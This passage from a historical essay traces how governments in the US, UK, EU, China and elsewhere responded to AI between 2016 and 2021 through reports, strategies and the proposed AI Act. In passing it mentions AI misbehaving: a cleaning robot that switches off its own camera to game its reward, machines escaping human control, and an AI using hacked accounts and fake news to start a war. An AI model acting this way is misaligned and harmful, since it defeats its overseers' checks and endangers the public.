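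Reactions among people concerned about advanced AI were mixed. MIRI, Muehlhauser's former institute, had submitted comments, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising", quoting the passage on long-term research. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) objected to the council's use of a common comparison between AI and the rise of mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

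President Obama took much the same position as his officials. In an interview with Wired magazine that October, he said he had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world than about hostile groups using AI to break into important systems. He was also concerned about the government's own equipment. He thought federal employees were nearly as talented as those in private companies, but he called the technology gap "massive" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2016).

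### What research the White House backed

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted it to spend more, especially on basic and long-term work that companies were unlikely to fund. Its reasons were mainly economic. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

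On the same day, the council published a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Its first strategy was long-term investment, on the grounds that deep learning and the World Wide Web had each taken more than 30 years to grow from early research into something useful. The plan listed general AI among the subjects for investment, so the administration was willing to fund work that might lead to superintelligence, even though it saw no need to plan around it. According to NITRD, most researchers thought general AI was decades away, and it would take "a long-term, sustained research effort to achieve it".

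It also backed research on safety. Dario Amodei, first author of a new paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, and the National Science and Technology Council quoted the paper at length. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It might learn habits on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet to find out what happens. These everyday examples were small versions of the argument about goals that Bostrom and Russell had been making. They made the problem look like ordinary engineering, and the council treated it that way. It recommended that AI researchers and safety professionals work towards "a mature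 field of AI safety engineering", modelled on safety engineering for aircraft and power plants.

NITRD looked further ahead in its strategy on safety, considering systems that might eventually rewrite their own software. It called for research on how to check that such a system still pursues its designers' original goals, how to build machines that infer what their users value, and how to give a machine values that it could not alter by modifying itself.

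The council also asked researchers how a government would know that general AI was approaching. Some said programs would handle broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house. Others expected a single method to replace several specialised ones. A third group pointed to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a program uses what it has learned from one task to pick up others quickly. The council gave the example of a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then readily learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, all of which chatbots now do. The council recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for such milestones and report to senior officials, that the government monitor progress in other countries, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was near.

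The requests for research on self-modifying machines and for monitoring progress toward general AI are the best signs in the American documents that people worried about advanced AI had some influence. These requests are much more specific than a call for more AI research money, and few people outside the small field of AI safety had any reason to make them. But the influence was limited, because a research plan only sets priorities and agencies still had to decide what to fund. Monitoring other countries would also have appealed to officials whose main concern was that a rival might get ahead.

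### Bias, jobs and weapons

The council made 23 recommendations in all, including some that addressed bias. Speakers at the workshops often brought up an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, published in May 2016, which found evidence of racial bias in software that some judges used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The council described the investigation and recommended that federal agencies take extra care to test systems that help decide about individuals. It also wanted agencies to review the terms of grants that states and cities might spend on such systems, so that the products would be transparent and show evidence of fairness. The big data reports had already raised the worry about bias before ProPublica's article. Still, the council's discussion of bias connected a documented harm to a proposal for reducing it, unlike the remarks of the "industry leaders".

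On 20 December, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report on jobs that the council had recommended completing by the end of the year. The White House expected automation to make the country richer but to disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. The council had already reported that the harm would fall mostly on people in lower-wage jobs. The White House wrote that "aggressive policy action will be needed" to help those who lost out. Officials had used no such language about superintelligence. The report proposed more investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for workers who had to change jobs. Obama had a month left in office, so his successor would decide what to do with these proposals.

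The administration declined to support the ban on autonomous weapons that Russell, Walsh and thousands of others had requested in July 2015. They wanted to ban weapons that lacked "meaningful human control", which the National Science and Technology Council called "an undefined term". The council said the American priority was to insist that all weapons comply with international humanitarian law. Since 2012 the Pentagon had required senior officials to review any weapon that could choose and attack targets with lethal force by itself, before formal development and again before use. The council recommended that the government finish writing a single policy on such weapons for all its agencies.

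### The House of Commons

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on 22 March 2016, according to the UK Parliament's record of the committee's papers, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. A week earlier AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, had finished a match in which it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match was the closest thing to a focusing event that year, but the dates alone do not show that it prompted the inquiry.

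The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that its chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first hearing, on 24 May, with Musk's 2014 remark about "summoning the demon". The witnesses included Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Stephen Muggleton, an AI researcher. The committee also had written evidence from the Royal Society and the weapons campaigners Article 36, and a joint submission from four groups concerned with existential risk or the long-term future: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute.

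The second hearing, on 28 June, took evidence from people who knew about work and education. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the witnesses included a vice chairman of the accountancy firm Deloitte; Rose Luckin, a professor of learning with digital technologies; and Michael Osborne, who worked on machine learning at Oxford. Osborne and Carl Frey had estimated in 2013 which occupations computers could take over. Galanos calls their study decisive in the public argument about job losses and says that people have used its alarming tables to justify regulating AI.

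The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) concentrated on present-day problems. The committee wanted AI systems to be transparent, accountable and free of bias, as the Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, reported with approval. It criticised the government for having no strategy for teaching people the skills they would need or for responding to the social and ethical dilemmas that AI raised. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, played down the more dramatic fears, saying in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* and that existing machines had "narrow and specific roles". She thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field but wanted careful scrutiny of AI's effects to begin at once.

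The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would develop principles to govern how people built and used AI, according to *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It is hard to say whose evidence persuaded the members, because a permanent body of experts would suit people who feared extinction and people worried about biased software or unclear liability equally well. Members clearly knew about the long-term warnings, one of which gave the chair her opening question, but the committee could have made the same proposal without them.

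The government replied on 16 January 2017 and did not create the commission. A Commons committee can put a subject on the agenda but cannot make ministers act.

### The European Parliament

The European Parliament started first. In 2015 its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to draw up civil law rules for robots, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a Parliament study of the resulting draft. Civil law decides, among other things, who pays when something causes damage. The working group delivered its draft on 31 May 2016 under the name of Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg.

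Lawmakers had practical reasons to act, because companies were already selling machines that could drive or fly without constant human control, and it was unclear who would be liable if one of them hurt somebody. The draft also noted that the United States, Japan, China and South Korea were considering or had already taken regulatory action, and that European industry could benefit from a coherent approach. It thus treated competition as a reason to regulate, although in Washington competition was mostly a reason to hold back.

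The draft also contained the most alarming statement about AI in any of the three inquiries. A recital, one of the introductory clauses in which the European Parliament gives its reasons for a resolution, stated that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It added that if people did not prepare, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

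Members of the European Parliament cut most of that recital from the version they adopted on 16 February 2017. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It dropped the timeframe of a few decades and the references to loss of control and the survival of the species. Members also cut back what Delvaux had written about possible job losses, according to JD Supra's *Regulate Frankenstein*. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that the resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but the Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

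Members asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, for a directive on liability for damage caused by robots. They also wanted a voluntary code of ethics for researchers and designers, and asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI to advise public authorities on technical, ethical and legal questions. The most disputed idea was that the most advanced robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. According to Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux felt obliged to tell the chamber that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such. The Commission did not have to follow any of these recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused.

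Members removed the recital's warning about the survival of the species but kept the recommendations for an agency, a code and liability rules. This suggests that the warning was not the reason for the recommendations, since members would probably have weakened them along with it if it had been. None of the three had much to do with extinction. Liability law, for example, provides compensation after harm has occurred, so it would be no use after extinction.

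### Galanos on "expanding experts"

In the best-known study of whether the warnings reached governments, *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of events from 2014 to 2018 and traced the effect of famous people's statements on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they carry authority from their own fields, where their expertise is undeniable, into AI, where their knowledge is questionable. Galanos concludes that their statements affected government documents while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking. In a conference talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) similarly criticized Bostrom, whose book, in Galanos's view, rests on suspicious data.

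The first part of the conclusion is right in that officials and legislators had heard the warnings. Blackwood quoted Musk, and the White House alluded to industry leaders. Delvaux's draft closely resembles Hawking's earlier statements, although it does not show where she got the idea. Galanos also notes that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking by name.

The White House report is an exception, because the National Science and Technology Council listed neither Hawking nor Musk among its references. It did list Müller and Bostrom's survey, the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico and Amodei's paper on safety. The members of the European Parliament drew on older sources for the fear of intelligent machines than the newspapers of 2014. Their resolution opened with Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague, and went on to discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional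 laws of robotics.

The claim that AI experts were absent is harder to accept, at least for the inquiries in Washington and London. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, co-chaired the White House subcommittee. The main professional association for AI research co-hosted a workshop, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science spoke at another, and DeepMind sent written comments. Muggleton and Osborne appeared before the Commons committee. Galanos may be right that journalists preferred physicists and billionaires, but both inquiries consulted specialists.

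Citing famous outsiders did not visibly change any recommendation in the three places. The council mentioned the industry leaders and then explained why their fears should not drive policy. The Commons committee mentioned Musk at the start but ended by discussing transparency, bias and skills. The proposals that did address advanced AI, such as research on self-modifying systems and the watch for milestones, were the kind specialists would make. Hawking and Musk had acted as problem brokers, and they may still have mattered indirectly. A White House workshop on the safety and control of AI would have been harder to justify if nobody outside the field had heard of the problem, and Musk had paid for some of the research on it. How much this mattered cannot be determined from the documents.

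Politicians also cited Hawking after the resolution. In December 2017, ten months later, Verhofstadt (2017), who led the liberal group in the European Parliament, argued that Europe must not hesitate over AI, and noted that Hawking had pointed to the legislative work European policymakers had already begun.

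## Strategies outside the United States, 2017–2021

Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, a month after the European Parliament adopted its resolution on robots. China, the United Arab Emirates, France, Britain and Germany followed within two years. These governments mostly wanted to grow richer from AI and worried that other countries would do so first. They also named risks, chiefly to jobs, privacy and fair treatment, and usually responded by paying for studies or setting up advisory bodies. The European Union went further in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed a binding law on AI that focused on the kinds of harm people were already documenting.

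### Counting the strategies

Dutton's *Building an AI World* (2018), written for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), surveyed national strategies up to November 2018. He defined a strategy as a set of coordinated policies with the clear aim of maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its drawbacks for the economy and society. He therefore left out the United States, where the federal government funded research and removed regulatory barriers but had no overarching strategy. He put only one other country, Russia, in the same group.

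CIFAR runs Canada's strategy, and under this definition Canada came first. But researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and a government institute wrote, in a book that Ding (2018) translated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, that China had followed both the United States and Canada. They were presumably counting the Obama administration's 2016 reports. Dutton's own total is inconsistent. He writes at one point that 18 countries followed Canada, but elsewhere he counts 18 strategies including Canada's.

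Nine of the 18 strategies came with funding. The other nine were guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy. Dutton sorted the strategies' contents into eight areas and judged how much money and attention each area received. Getting industry to use AI ranked first in eight strategies and scientific research in seven. Inclusion ranked last overall, just below preparing workers for the future. The ethics area covered committees, standards and research on systems that can explain their decisions. Dutton had no area for keeping control of very advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, similarly found that many national initiatives aimed at productivity and competitiveness.

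Governments might have acted because they feared harm from AI or because they feared falling behind. Fear of harm would be likely to lead to proposals for rules, tests or inspectors, while fear of falling behind would lead to spending on laboratories and companies and to comparisons with rivals. Most strategies contain some of each, so their spending and legal duties are better evidence of motive than their wording. Some European governments also wrote strategies because the European Commission asked them to. In December 2018 it told every EU member state to have one by the middle of 2019, as Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) note in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. A European strategy from 2019 is therefore weak evidence of either fear.

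The six strategies below all came before that deadline.

| Country and date | Money | Stated reason | Risks named | Rules proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, March 2017 | C$125 million over five years | Train and keep researchers; lead in AI | None specific; a programme to study social and legal effects | None |
| China, July 2017 | No total; output targets for industry | Growth, international competition, security, social stability | Jobs, privacy, law and ethics, security | Ethical norms by 2020, first laws by 2025, safety assessment |
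| United Arab Emirates, October 2017 | No total | Cheaper and better government; a new industry | Few | None binding |
| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion by 2022 | Research strength; a French and European alternative | Opaque algorithms, privacy, inequality | Framework for self-driving vehicles by 2022 |
| Britain, April 2018 | Up to £950 million, public and private | Productivity; a leading place in AI | Misuse of data, loss of public trust | None binding; advisory bodies |
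| Germany, November 2018 | About €3 billion by 2025 | Industrial competitiveness | Changes to work, discrimination, loss of self-determination | Review of existing law |

### Canada

Canada feared losing its AI researchers to American companies. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton had done much of the work behind modern AI, and those companies were hiring their colleagues and students. The federal government gave CIFAR C$125 million, about US$100 million, to support institutes in the three cities.

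The OECD lists four goals for Canada's strategy: more researchers and graduates, three linked centres of excellence, a national research community and a programme on the economic, ethical and legal implications of AI. Only the last concerned possible harm, and it funded study of the subject. Hinton and Bengio had signed the open letter of January 2015, and Sutton had said that superhuman machines would escape human control. The government had AI research to fund because these three were in Canada, but its strategy barely reflects their worries.

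### China and the defeats at Go

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The council's reasons, as given in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), were that AI had become "a new focus of international competition", that developed countries were treating it as a major strategy, and that China needed a new engine of growth. The council wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to produce more than 1 trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion). Ding calculated that the 2020 target alone meant a tenfold increase in three years. Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *AI development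 plan shows China's vision* (2017).

The council also expected AI to help maintain social stability. It wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", a use of AI that many people elsewhere would have considered dangerous.

China's plan listed risks that included job losses, violations of privacy and challenges to law and international norms. It told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It called for rules on civil and criminal liability, a way to trace who was responsible for a system's actions, and supervision of algorithms from design to use. It came closest to addressing the fear of losing control when it promised to study shared international problems such as "robot alienation", an ambiguous phrase. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) called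 the recognition that AI would need law and ethics unusually foresighted. They also compared the plan as a whole to a Santa's list, with little on how to achieve its aims except by spending money.

Many accounts trace the plan to AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go. The program beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that these defeats played a role, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. They called the Lee Sedol match a "Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Beijing who had run Google's Chinese business, made the comparison famous. His account, in TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*, begins with the 19-year-old Ke squirming in his chair.

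Officials' actions offer some support for this. Military thinkers held a workshop in April 2016 on what the match against Lee meant for command decisions in war, and Ding reports that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their highest point of the year just after the match. But the government barred news outlets from covering Ke's match, so that match can hardly have influenced policy by stirring up the public. It also came too late to have started the government's push on AI, because officials had already made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" a state megaproject in February 2017, which brings substantial funding.

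AI had entered Chinese policy before either match. The State Council included it in the 2015 "Internet Plus" programme, which was meant to spread online technology through the economy. In May 2016 four agencies issued a three-year AI plan to carry out that programme. Their aim was to "cultivate new momentum for economic development", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The megaprojects followed a model from 2006. Creemers and colleagues also saw a bureaucratic motive. They thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was declining, had driven the 2017 plan to stay relevant. The ministry got an office to run the plan, which mentioned none of the other three agencies behind the 2016 plan.

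AlphaGo probably made an existing proposal more urgent and easier to win support for, much as Sputnik had in 1957. Washington was another influence. Ding found that Chinese searches for AI rose sharply when the White House published its first report in October 2016, and he cites analysts who saw similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. He warns that American observers tend to assume that others react to events as they would. If the analysts are right, though, the Obama reports had more effect on policy in Beijing than in Washington, where a new president had taken over.

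The public warnings also reached China. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), which made the case for what became the megaproject, described AlphaGo's victory and then quoted Hawking's 2014 remark to the BBC about the end of the human race. Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, used the remark to show how much attention AI was getting, and treated it as a reason to take AI seriously but not as a reason for caution. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, and he based his argument for AI 2.0 on China's needs in medicine, manufacturing, cities and the environment. In November 2017 he became head of the committee that advises the government on the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

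The Chinese documents support the fear of falling behind, together with the state's interest in control. Ding considered economic benefit the main immediate motive.

### Putin and the idea of a race

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He also said, in remarks that few people repeated, that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that nobody should monopolise it, and that Russia would share what it knew.

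Three days later Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between states for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He took Putin's remark as evidence that the competition itself was dangerous. Others, including Americans who wanted a larger federal effort, quoted it as a reason to compete harder. Both sides could use the remark because it was short and came from the head of a nuclear power.

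Putin's remark is poor evidence of why governments adopted AI strategies. Canada and China had already published theirs when he spoke. The French prime minister commissioned a national AI report a week later, on 8 September, but that is too soon to infer a connection from the dates. Russia itself did not adopt a national strategy until October 2019.

### The United Arab Emirates

In October 2017 the United Arab Emirates announced an AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama, who was 27, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. No other country had such a minister. The government planned to use AI in transport, health, education, energy and other public services. It wanted to cut costs and build an industry that did not depend on oil.

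Neither fear explains very well why the Emirates appointed a minister for AI. The country had no established lead to defend, and its government described AI almost entirely as an opportunity. Appointing a minister was an inexpensive way to tell investors that the country wanted their business. The minister could later propose rules, but the strategy did not depend on them.

### France

France's strategy began with a long report and ended with a shorter list of commitments. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led the work, which included hearings with 400 experts and a public consultation with 1,639 participants. Bareis and Katzenbach's *Global AI race* describes the report's four priorities as health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Villani wanted algorithms that people could inspect and a public laboratory to study how AI would change work. He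 also wanted France to exploit its economic advantages.

President Macron presented France's AI strategy on 29 March 2018. He said AI held a "Promethean promise" that must not become a "dystopia", and warned that democracies could succumb to an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology became a means of control. He committed €1.5 billion over his term, most of it to research and industrial projects. He also wanted companies and public bodies to pool their data, because he saw access to data as an advantage in the global competition.

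Macron took up only two of Villani's four sectors, health and transport, and left out the proposals on work. Bareis and Katzenbach found the gap between the report and the government's commitments striking. The speech is evidence for both explanations, and the budget is evidence for the one based on fear of falling behind.

### Britain

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, reviewed the AI industry for the British government and made 18 recommendations in October 2017. Many of these went into the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement between the government and industry. The deal included research money, fellowships, training, and more than £300 million of private investment, according to Dutton. It also supported a Centre for Data Ethics and an AI Council to advise ministers. The centre partly reversed the government's earlier refusal to create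 the standing commission that the Commons committee wanted in 2016. It could advise but had no power to stop a company from doing anything.

Ten days before the deal, a House of Lords committee published a report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The Lords were more concerned with harm than ministers were. They wanted a code of five principles for the whole field, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They asked the Law Commission to examine liability and criticised the government for defining autonomous weapons more narrowly than other countries did. But they thought a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage. They also thought Britain could do well in AI ethics, since it could not match American or Chinese spending.

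The government's document suggests a fear of falling behind, and the Lords' report a mixture of that fear and the fear of harm. The fear of harm did not produce a binding rule in either document.

### Germany

Germany released its AI strategy late, in November 2018, under the label "AI made in Germany", and committed about €3 billion up to 2025. Much of the strategy concerned manufacturing and the Mittelstand, the small and medium-sized firms that employ a large share of German workers. The government had warned in its broader technology strategy that August that "the fast beat the slow" in this phase of digitalisation.

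German officials wrote about work at more length than most. They said that employers should consult workers when they introduced AI, and that machines should take over burdensome tasks and leave people those that need empathy or creativity. They also promised to protect each citizen's self-determination. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites a study by Jens Hälterlein that connects this human-centred language to ordoliberalism, a German tradition in which the state sets a framework of rules and lets firms compete within it. That would explain why the government saw no conflict between promoting the industry and talking about limits. Fear of falling behind is the stronger motive in the German documents, but the concern for workers was also real, given the influence of German trade unions.

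### Why mentions of risk prove little

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They read each document closely, grouped its themes and worked out how the themes fitted together as an argument. All four governments told nearly the same story:

1. AI is a historic change that will happen whatever anyone does.
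2. Other countries are competing for it, and a country that loses will be poorer and less secure.
3. The outcome is uncertain, with much to hope for and much to fear, so the nation needs its leaders to act.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the third step fits badly with the first. If nobody can stop or redirect AI, it is unclear what leaders are supposed to decide.

The countries wanted AI for different purposes. The French government described a humanist project under state leadership, and the German government stressed industry and constitutional values. The Trump administration praised free markets and the American worker. China's leaders imagined an orderly, closely monitored society. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions can become self-fulfilling, because governments fund what they have promised and then need it to succeed.

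Their method is interpretive, and another reader might have grouped the themes differently. They also suggest that the pattern may apply to nanotechnology or quantum computing, in which case it reflects how governments promote technology more than anything specific to AI. But their finding weakens the common inference that a danger mentioned in a strategy caused the strategy, since leaders can mention a danger because it makes their leadership look necessary.

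Bucher and colleagues found both fears in a larger group of 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. Finland's officials warned of large-scale unemployment, Belgium's of recruitment software that favoured men, and the Dutch government of violations of privacy. In the same documents, governments also warned of being left behind. Belgium's authorities said the country was "at risk of falling behind", and the Czech government wrote of a "global race for technological dominance". The harms quoted in the study are ordinary social ones, and none concerns human extinction.

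One of the three researchers also sat in on committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts. One expert said that the president had imposed the rhetoric in one country, and that another strategy was about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. Another complained that media "hysteria" about AI had become unbearable. Officials hoped a strategy would calm the hysteria and turn it into support for action. China's plan similarly includes a section on guiding public opinion so that AI's development would become "a consensus in all of society".

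Three anonymous interviews suggest that public alarm may have helped put AI on the agenda while giving officials a reason to reassure people about it. The published texts would not reveal this effect, but the interviews cannot establish a general pattern across Europe.

### The European Union's path to a law

The European Commission's initial aims were much like those of the national governments. Its April 2018 communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, set three aims, which Bucher and colleagues summarise as raising Europe's technological and industrial capacity, preparing for social and economic change, and ensuring an appropriate ethical and legal framework based on EU values and fundamental rights. The Commission was worried about Europe's lower private investment in AI, which it estimated at €2.4–3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

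But the EU had unusual tools for the third aim. The General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, already restricted fully automated decisions about people. The EU also had decades of product-safety law requiring manufacturers to show that a toy or medical device is safe before selling it. In Kingdon's terms, the EU had a solution more readily available than most other governments did, and it had a smaller AI industry to object.

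The Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it. In April 2019 they published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

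The guidelines were not legally binding. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry had too many seats and that colleagues had removed the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out some uses of AI.

The list of "critical concerns" that remained covered the tracking of individuals, systems that hide the fact that they are machines, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. The experts wrote that some people counted superintelligence among these longer-term dangers, while many others thought this unrealistic. The group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His membership gave the people most worried about extinction a direct role in the process, and they obtained a cautious paragraph on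 longer-term dangers.

The ethics work became a legislative project after Ursula von der Leyen, seeking the Parliament's support to become Commission president, pledged in July 2019 to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. The Commission did not propose a law in that time, but in February 2020 it published a white paper setting out options for legislation.

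The white paper's examples of what worried the Commission included a self-driving car that fails to recognise an object on the road, facial analysis that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and software for predicting reoffending that shows racial and gender bias. ProPublica had reported this last kind of problem in 2016. The Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI, which mainly meant systems used in a sensitive sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. According to a leaked draft, officials had also considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, but they dropped the idea.

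On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. It sorted uses of AI into levels of risk:

- **Prohibited.** The Commission wanted to ban systems that manipulate people in harmful ways they cannot notice, systems that exploit vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. It also wanted to stop police from identifying people in public by their faces in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.
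- **High-risk.** This covered safety components of regulated products and a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Providers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow human oversight and assess their systems before selling them, in most cases without an outside inspector.
- **Limited risk.** Chatbots would have to make clear that they were machines, and people who published deepfakes would have to label them.
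- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, would face no new duties.

The European Commission's proposed law covered nearly the whole field of AI and set maximum fines of €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. China also issued binding rules at the end of 2021, but they covered only recommendation algorithms.

The Commission's proposal addressed three of the experts' five concerns, at least in part: tracking, undisclosed AI systems and the scoring of citizens. The Commission excluded military systems, including autonomous weapons, and proposed nothing on superintelligence. It built the Act around health, safety and fundamental rights, which in practice meant accidents, discrimination, surveillance and manipulation.

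Fear of harm therefore shaped the AI Act much more than it shaped any national strategy, though economic aims mattered too. The Commission argued that people would use AI more readily if they trusted it, and that one European law would spare companies from following 27 different ones. Not everyone accepted its approach. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft. The respondents disagreed about what AI is, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene.

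People who feared superintelligence had a more basic objection to the Commission's design, which regulated AI according to its intended use and took little account of how capable it was. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk even if it was simple, while the provider of a far more powerful general-purpose chatbot might have had to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine. Lawmakers tried to fill this gap after ChatGPT appeared.

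## The United States without a federal AI policy, 2017–2020

The Obama administration published its three AI reports in its last four months and left the next president to act on them. Donald Trump's administration did not announce a coordinated programme until February 2019. By then Canada, China, France, Britain and Germany had one, and Americans were arguing over how the delay was hurting them. Some wanted the government to protect people from AI, but many more in Washington wanted it to help American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones.

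### How the gap arose

Obama's 2016 inquiry had produced recommendations, a research plan and a subcommittee of officials, but no statute, so a new president was not obliged to continue the work. In *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*, Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, found that Obama's officials left office before they could carry out most of their plans, and that AI policymaking under Trump "got off to a slow start". Trump also left the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had run the inquiry, without a director until January 2019.

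The best-known sign of indifference came from Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who said in an interview on 24 March 2017 that the loss of human jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away (Axios, *Mnuchin*, 2017). Three months earlier, the White House had expected automation to disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist who had studied automation and employment for years, told GeekWire (2017) that the remark was "utterly shocking".

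Mnuchin later backed away from the remark, telling the House Ways and Means Committee that he had meant something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, Inverse reported. According to Axios, he now accepted that self-driving cars would arrive soon and that "our workers do need to be prepared". His explanation makes some sense, since the White House council had also thought that machines with a person's full range of abilities were decades away. But software can replace a driver or a clerk without having all those abilities. One official's offhand, retracted remark is weak evidence of what a whole administration thought. People kept quoting it partly because the administration had said so little else about AI.

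### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk repeated his request for regulation, this time to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval of Nevada, the association's new chairman, had invited him, according to Rindels in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. In 2014 Nevada had given Tesla $1.3 billion in incentives to build a battery factory there. Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said that they would do everything better than people, but that he was more worried about "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

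In e-Discovery Team's transcript *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk argued for regulating AI early. He said that governments normally set up a regulator only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested and years have passed. He considered that delay tolerable for car crashes or faulty drugs, which hurt some people but leave society intact. But if AI could destroy civilisation, he argued, nobody would get the chance to learn from the mistake.

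His other argument was about competition. A company that paused to check its system would fall behind, its rivals would "crush" it, and its shareholders would ask why it was not moving faster. A regulator could make every company pause at once. This is the stronger argument because it applies to any danger that costs money to prevent, even one that could not cause extinction. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'* (Morris, 2017) reports Musk's example of a lesser danger, in which an AI system might use hacked accounts and fake news to start a war and so raise the value of defence investments.

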